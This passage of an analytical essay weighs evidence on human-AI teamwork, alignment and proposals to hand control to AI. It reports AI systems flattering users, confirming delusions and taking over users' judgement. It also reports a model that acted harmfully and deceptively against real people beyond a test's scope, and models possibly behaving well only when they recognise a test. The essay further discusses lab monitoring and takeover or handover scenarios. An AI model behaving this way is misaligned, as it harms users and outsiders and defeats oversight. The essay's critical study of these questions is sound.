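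Studies of people working with AI through screens and keyboards test cooperation with AI, so they bear on merging with it through implants only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for judgement, because a person who can overrule an AI has to know when to do so, however fast the connection between them. It is weakest for an implant that improves the person's own thinking, which nobody has built.

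### Chess teams

When Vinge proposed mixed chess teams in 1993, programs could already beat almost all humans. He wanted to know how a person might use that power "to get something even better".

Garry Kasparov played a computer-assisted chess match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Each player used a computer, and they tied 3–3 over six games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both men, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

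In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won against teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at running chess software, which mattered more than chess skill.

The advantage of mixed teams of people and programs in chess seems to have faded. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit in adding a person to a strong program. At a large tournament in 2017, a program came first and the best mixed team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, and Kasparov still said that year that a team with a suitable operator could beat the best machines. People still had something to contribute for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion, and perhaps for twice as long. Most work is messier than chess, so human help may last longer elsewhere.

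### When the pair beats the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). A g of 0.5 means the human-AI pairs scored half a standard deviation higher.

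| Pairs compared with | Which tasks | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better partner alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better partner alone | Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better partner alone | Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better partner alone | People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
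| The better partner alone | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did a good deal better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than its better member alone. The last two rows are the most relevant to merger. They show that the pair outperformed both members when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One set of experiments used the same design to test people, AI, and pairs of the two on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pairs 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pairs 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves over the machine.

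Some arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a person sees the AI's answer and may overrule it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person overrules. The pair's accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)c − as

The person improves the result only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy the figure is 9, and at 99% it is 99. Someone whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from improving the result to making it worse as the AI becomes more accurate.

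A person and an AI can also divide a task between them. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either the person or the machine alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative. Vinge complained in 1993 that decision software was too much like an oracle, and he wanted the user to guide the program as well. Thirty years later, researchers had hardly tested his alternative. They had put far more effort into having the AI explain its advice or state its confidence, and neither made a significant difference.

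Creative work is the most encouraging case. The gain in the table could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think the difference arises because creative tasks contain a lot of routine work. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel covered 28 studies of creativity with generative AI. People using AI did better than people without it (g = 0.27), while AI alone scored about the same as people alone. This suggests that people using AI may also do better than AI alone, although the two comparisons come from different sets of studies. But the AI users' ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). If everyone's ideas move closer to what the same few models suggest, each person contributes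 less of their own.

### Trials with chatbots

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI much weaker than today's, but later trials with chatbots have found the same problem. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. It would have helped the doctors who had access to it much more if they had known how to use it.

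Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a larger trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in an imaginary medical case and what to do about it. Three chatbots, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right condition when the chatbot suggested it.

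This result gives some support to Musk's hope that a better link would help. An implant that could pass on symptoms the user forgot to mention might close part of the gap. It would help less when the user gets several answers and cannot tell which one is right.

### METR's programmers

In its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks they had chosen from their own work. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Fortune reports that the slowdown also surprised Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who worked on the study.

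The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI avoided the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

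Neither trial tested AI alone, so they measure how much AI helps the person but not how much the person helps the AI. People are still better at some work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organisation's own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee. If the pattern in the older experiments still holds, a person and an AI should do better together on this kind of work.

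### Losing the skill to check

Relying on AI may make people worse at the work they are supposed to check. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

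A drop of six percentage points is large and might leave some patients' cancers undetected. But the study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the difference. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been more rushed, because the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI, then test both groups without it.

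Two experiments suggest that AI can hinder people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster.

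These experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but they don't confirm that experienced doctors lose skills they already have. If such a loss does happen, it would lower *c*, the share of the AI's mistakes that the person catches, just when a more accurate AI requires better judgement from that person. People with permanent implants might never have to work without AI, so they could safely forget a great deal, but they would still need to notice when it was wrong.

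### How much work AI companies leave to people

AI companies have the best models and the most practice in using them, so they may show where other workplaces are heading. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth of five levels above zero on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At this level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached one of these two levels, and none had reached the fifth, where no human takes part.

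However, supervision can involve very little human review. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most urgent cases to humans. Researchers also look at what their own agents produce, but they can't read everything the agents do.

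Google DeepMind's figures suggest a larger human role. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that people handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would reach half around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion, or in 2030 if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month. Two measurements are too few to tell which path it will follow, if either. People were still essential to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

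Both companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic based its estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and Google DeepMind relied partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. They also count different things, so the 26% and the 88% do not contradict each other. Each company has reasons to make AI's role look large to investors and manageable to regulators. In October, Google DeepMind's safety report found no significant acceleration of its research. A month later its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

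In an outside review of Anthropic, METR's researchers learned that AI mostly assists people there and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that this could soon change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and there is good reason to agree, because the programmers who thought they were faster were actually slower.

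Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. This could be true even if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest at its old speed, the whole would go about twice as fast, and the remaining 45% would then take up about 90% of the time. The company would still need people for that part, but their work would limit its overall speed, which gives it a strong reason to automate that work next.

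### Forecasters against bots

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap about 94% of the time.

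Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weaker members can hurt a team of machines too.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Humans came third and fourth.

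Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that combining superforecasters with AI works best. That may be right, and the four professionals who beat every bot evidently know something worth adding. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and extend their analysis. The Metaculus professionals may therefore have used AI too. If they relied on it heavily, the summer result means that ten of the best human forecasters using AI could not measurably beat AI alone.

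## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about staying aligned

Losing the lead to AI would matter less if AI reliably acted in people's interests. Kurzweil expected it to, because he thought an open market would reject AI that did not embody widely held human values. Nobody could check this in 2005, but hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, and the companies that sell them record which answers customers like. If Kurzweil is right, the answers people like should mostly be the ones that serve them well.

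### Values in ordinary conversations

His best support comes from everyday use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each answer, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to shape it. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the list could include "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and found the lists accurate 98.8% of the time.

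Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude usually went along with the values that users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when people asked for something that Anthropic's rules probably forbid. A few answers showed undesirable values, which helped Anthropic find users who might have bypassed the model's training.

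This is mostly decent behaviour on a very large scale, but the market did not produce it alone. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the values found in the study closely match that aim. Kurzweil could reply that Anthropic does this partly because customers would reject a nasty chatbot, and he would probably be right. The study also covers only the values expressed in the answers, not whether users ended up better off.

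Other research finds benefits. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people did much better with AI than without it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that can talk people out of a false belief could presumably also talk them into one, so the benefit depends on what its makers trained it to do.

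### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers, and that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

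Before releasing an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

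OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it" (Fortune, 2025).

Kurzweil's supporters could point out that OpenAI corrected the update within days. It had become a big news story, as Willison notes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and companies dislike such publicity. But users in the trial had approved the update, so OpenAI had to overrule them to fix it. The correction was easier because the flattery was crude enough to notice and the company could restore the previous version.

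### Flattery in experiments

Less obvious flattery was widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

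The researchers then ran three experiments in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical AI for eight rounds. The table compares average ratings from people who got flattery and people who got criticism.

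| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, people rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions on these measures would have released the flattering one. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". The second experiment in the table, which Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version did not include, tested whether a warning label would help. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

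The experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery by itself. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. No one could establish who had been at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Outsiders had already judged the imagined disputes, which avoids this problem, and the effects there were larger. Newer models may also flatter less than the ones in this study.

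### Letting AI decide

A flattered user still makes the decision, but some users let the AI make it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not fit the person's own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where he wants.

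Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

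Most of these conversations only created a risk. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent romantic or family messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. All these figures are rough, since a Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

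Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

This contrast helps explain why users can prefer answers that don't benefit them. People rate an answer on what they know at the time. Someone who regrets sending a message will give a bad rating to the advice to send it, but someone who now believes in an imaginary conspiracy will be grateful to the AI that confirmed it. The worst deceptions can therefore earn good ratings. People also tend to rate answers soon after reading them, while the damage to a friendship may take months to appear. And some of the harm falls on people who have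 no chance to rate the chatbot, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

Companies do not have to build these preferences into their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model, of the kind developers use in training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it answers to 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often this behaviour occurred, so the scoring model neither favoured such answers, as users seem to, nor discouraged them.

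Over the year to late 2025, these risks became more common in the conversations that users rated. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were giving ratings.

### Harmful conduct in a test

An AI that works alone for hours can also harm people who never used it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security task on a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and it took harmful and deceptive action against real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the incident as serious, although it caused no real-world harm. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment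 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The test conditions made such conduct more likely. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and that a setup mistake had left the task with no apparent solution. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave in ordinary work.

In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Making it clearer that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce how often it went ahead, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

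This is evidence against Musk's view that faster communication would improve alignment. The model could already state the fact that should have stopped it, and giving it more information did not help. Its fault may have been poor reasoning rather than indifference to harm, since it often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But its mistakes always favoured this conclusion, which suited finishing the task.

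Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made them safer, or they may have recognised the test. If they behaved well only because they recognised it, the improvement might disappear in real use.

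Severe incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from testing and training. The search found four other cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and nothing else as severe. However, only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to harm outsiders.

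### From today's AI to superintelligence

Kurzweil's premise is false as a general rule. People often prefer AI that makes their judgement worse, and when OpenAI gave that preference too much weight, it released a model that broke the company's own rules. Customers do punish faults they can see, so a weaker version of the premise may be true.

Mythos 5 is a less direct test of the market because only approved organisations could use it. But its behaviour shows that good values don't come automatically, even when developers try to instil them. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such behaviour.

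A superintelligence would probably be much better than GPT-4o at working out what people like to hear. If its makers still rewarded it for winning approval, its flattery could be too subtle for anyone to notice. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o because they could judge the conversations for themselves. People checking a superintelligence might not be able to judge its conversations, so they would need other ways to tell whether its advice was good.

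The failures in these studies don't show that alignment is impossible, because they reflect the methods of 2025 and 2026, and later methods may work better. OpenAI identified reward signals that had probably contributed to the flattery, and promised to test for it before future releases. Developers could also ask users weeks later whether the advice had worked out. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and want regulators to consider requiring tests before release.

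Good behaviour in today's models is not strong evidence about superintelligence either. People can still inspect, retrain or switch off these models, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about AI that nobody can correct. UK AISI has also described tests for misalignment as "still nascent".

For people who hope to merge with AI, the studies of users are more worrying. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the humans in those teams pass on the AI's judgements as their own, the teams could succeed while acting on values that none of their human members hold. The same could happen inside a merged mind. Users who had adopted false beliefs were pleased with Claude's advice, and the human part of a merged mind might be just as pleased with advice from the machine part.

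## What AI builders propose and what the public wants

The people building advanced AI disagree about what should happen once it surpasses humans. Some hope to merge with it, as Singularitarians expect. Others want to make way for it, hand it control or keep it under human control, and some of their critics don't want anyone to build it. Public statements show which futures people will defend openly, but they are imperfect evidence of anyone's aims, since executives also speak with investors, regulators and rivals in mind. Polls can only partly show whether the public would consent to those futures.

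### Altman and Musk on merging

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The Nation contrasts this with his earlier enthusiasm for merging humans with AI. But according to Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI*, Altman was writing about jobs, and he predicted new and perhaps more satisfying ones. He did not say in the post whether he still wants a merger.

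Sam Altman's other statements from 2026 are mixed. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in September he called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable" and said AI must always serve people. But Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling The New Yorker the same year that he would count it as winning if "people crazy uplevel". He also backs Merge Labs.

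In 2017 Altman wanted humans and AI to merge because he expected them to fight if they stayed separate species. If AI can remain a tool that serves people, there is no rival species, and people would not need to merge with it for protection. They might still want enhancement for its own sake.

Musk told The Economist on 23 July 2026 that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans would probably not be in control within ten, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026). Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he called it an illusion to think he could control something far more intelligent than himself, and compared the future relationship between AI and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. He still would not press a stop button if one existed, because he thinks extraordinary abundance is the most likely outcome.

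Musk's timetable for AI is hard to reconcile with his hope that Neuralink will help people keep up. The company probably can't sell its first implant before about the end of 2029. On his timetable, that would leave only about a year and a half to turn a device for paralysed people into one that lets healthy people match an AI more intelligent than all of humanity.

### Making way for AI

Successionists think AI should replace humans as the beings who decide what happens. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that no single government or shared point of view could make humanity stop, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession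 to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, and he encouraged people to think of it as parents think of their children's success.

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept much of this argument, but they conclude that governments must prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They differ from Sutton on his first step, a political claim that an effective treaty would prove wrong. Even if he is right that succession will happen, that does not mean people should welcome it.

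The successionist view attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page comes from other people's accounts of what he said. The Nation quotes one in which he welcomed digital life as a new stage in the evolution of the cosmos and was almost sure things would turn out well if people did not restrain digital minds. In the magazine's account, Page also expected humans to merge with AI, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. On this view, humans who merged with AI might still not survive, because they could lose that competition.

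Ginevra Davis (2026) treats the idea in a more literary way in *The Silicon Man*, an essay for the technology publication Arena Magazine. She takes up Musk's old worry that humanity is a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, and suggests that humans may exist to bring such a mind into being. She points out that people often play this part for one another, as immigrants at Ellis Island did for their descendants. But those immigrants chose to make the journey and usually raised the children who benefited from it, whereas most people have had no say in whether AI companies build a successor and may have no bond with it.

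In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just a bootloader, but in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared they were. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, read it similarly. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) instead treats the post as a new version of his old warning, from someone who still worries about safety.

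The post doesn't fully support either reading. Musk described what would count as success for a bootloader, without saying that humans should be one or should die out. But he no longer expressed regret about the idea, and the post and his July remarks together suggest that he has accepted losing control.

### Handing over control

Unlike successionists, supporters of handover want humans to benefit. The blogger Scott Alexander defended handover in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026), on Astral Codex Ten. He compares government to a service that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. He says we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat lawmaking differently. He describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest.

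Alexander calls the weakest "Kemalist AI". Would-be tyrants currently depend on workers and soldiers who believe in democracy, but AI could replace both. If military AI obeys the president, the president can stage a coup, and if several officials must approve every order, they can stage one together. His solution is to align the AI with democracy, so that it would refuse anyone's order to help with a coup.

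The name suggests a weakness, because the Turkish army repeatedly overthrew elected governments in defence of Kemalism, the ideology of Turkey's founder, Kemal Atatürk. An AI army that protected democracy would also have to judge when an elected leader had gone too far, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

In "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a candidate that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, and is wiser than its human rivals. Many people might vote for such a candidate, but real voters would first have to find out whether it had these qualities, and tests for misalignment are not yet reliable enough for that.

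"Parliament of Angels" leaves more to individuals. Each citizen trains an AI on their political views, perhaps with essays or a questionnaire. The AI then negotiates with other citizens' AIs and votes as the citizen would with more intelligence, knowledge and time. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, except that each person has a separate representative and can override it. The override is an important safeguard, but people might seldom use it. Some Claude users gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, and citizens might be just as pleased with an AI that had gradually changed their politics.

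In the strongest version, called "God", people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. This is very different from an AI that refuses to join a coup, although both put AI in a position of control. People who oppose "handover" may be thinking of only one of these.

The most detailed plan that includes a handover of power to AI is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, whereas its previous scenario was a forecast. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the delay would replace a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development, giving researchers time to solve alignment. According to Torres,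 people in the scenario eventually hand all power to AI systems they have come to trust.

Ten years would help alignment researchers more than anyone hoping to enhance humans first. A child born in 2028 after embryo selection would be 12 in 2040, and implants would have to improve enormously by then. In this plan, as in Yudkowsky's early one, people would have to trust the AI before it could do much to enhance them.

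### A handover that nobody chooses

Ball argues that humans might hand over control without anyone deciding that they should. In "The Silent Consensus", an essay on his site Hyperdimensional adapted from a Harvard lecture, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happens across the economy, companies may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

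The process Ball describes is close to gradual disempowerment, but he is mainly interested in what AI builders believe about it. He thinks many of them privately regard the end of human primacy as inevitable, or can't imagine a realistic alternative. Some look forward to it and others are resigned to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who was resigned to it. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option. These are conversations and impressions, so they cannot show how common the belief is.

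Ball rejects the outcome he describes. He argues that people need not be the most intelligent to hold authority, because they have lives that go well or badly and a civilisation they built. He does not lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is a good reply to Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection, since voting is also a way for people to take part in running their own lives. But it does not explain how people could keep their authority when companies profit from doing without them, which Ball admits is hard to describe.

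Enhancement would solve Ball's problem only if it made people worth keeping in the process. He already assumes that people who use AI still slow the company down. In the experiments on human-AI teams, this tended to happen once the AI was better at the task.

### Keeping control, or not building it

In November 2026 several AI executives publicly rejected handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept it, and Altman said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for people's "agency and control" would be a terrible sales pitch. Axios then reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", because efficiency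 never justifies giving up self-determination.

Amodei distinguished governing people from completing tasks. He was willing to let AI design a drug or write a whole program, but thought some uses might need limits. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks that the Anthropic chief did not address in his reply. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to humans, and in February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Neither remark contradicts his reply outright, since the first was a prediction and the second may have been about tasks. But a person who follows an AI's orders all day has lost some control, even if humans still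 hold elections.

Amodei accused other companies of talking about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* quotes him calling such talk "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Anthropic also had reason to reassure people, because it had listed its shares on the stock market a week earlier. The share of work that all these companies delegate to AI is better evidence of their stance on human control than their slogans are, and that share is rising.

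The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no real plan. He considers Amodei's statements consistent and the accusation against Amodei uncharitable, but doubts that "democratic control" of superintelligence means anything definite. Two researchers he discusses reject handover. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows Ball's silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to use AI to monitor AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says that this would require limiting how fast AI advances, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce such a limit.

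Mowshowitz concludes that the only acceptable alternative to handover is not to build superintelligence. Not building it would also rule out most of what Singularitarians hope for, at least for now. People could still pursue drugs, implants and embryo selection at the slower pace of medicine.

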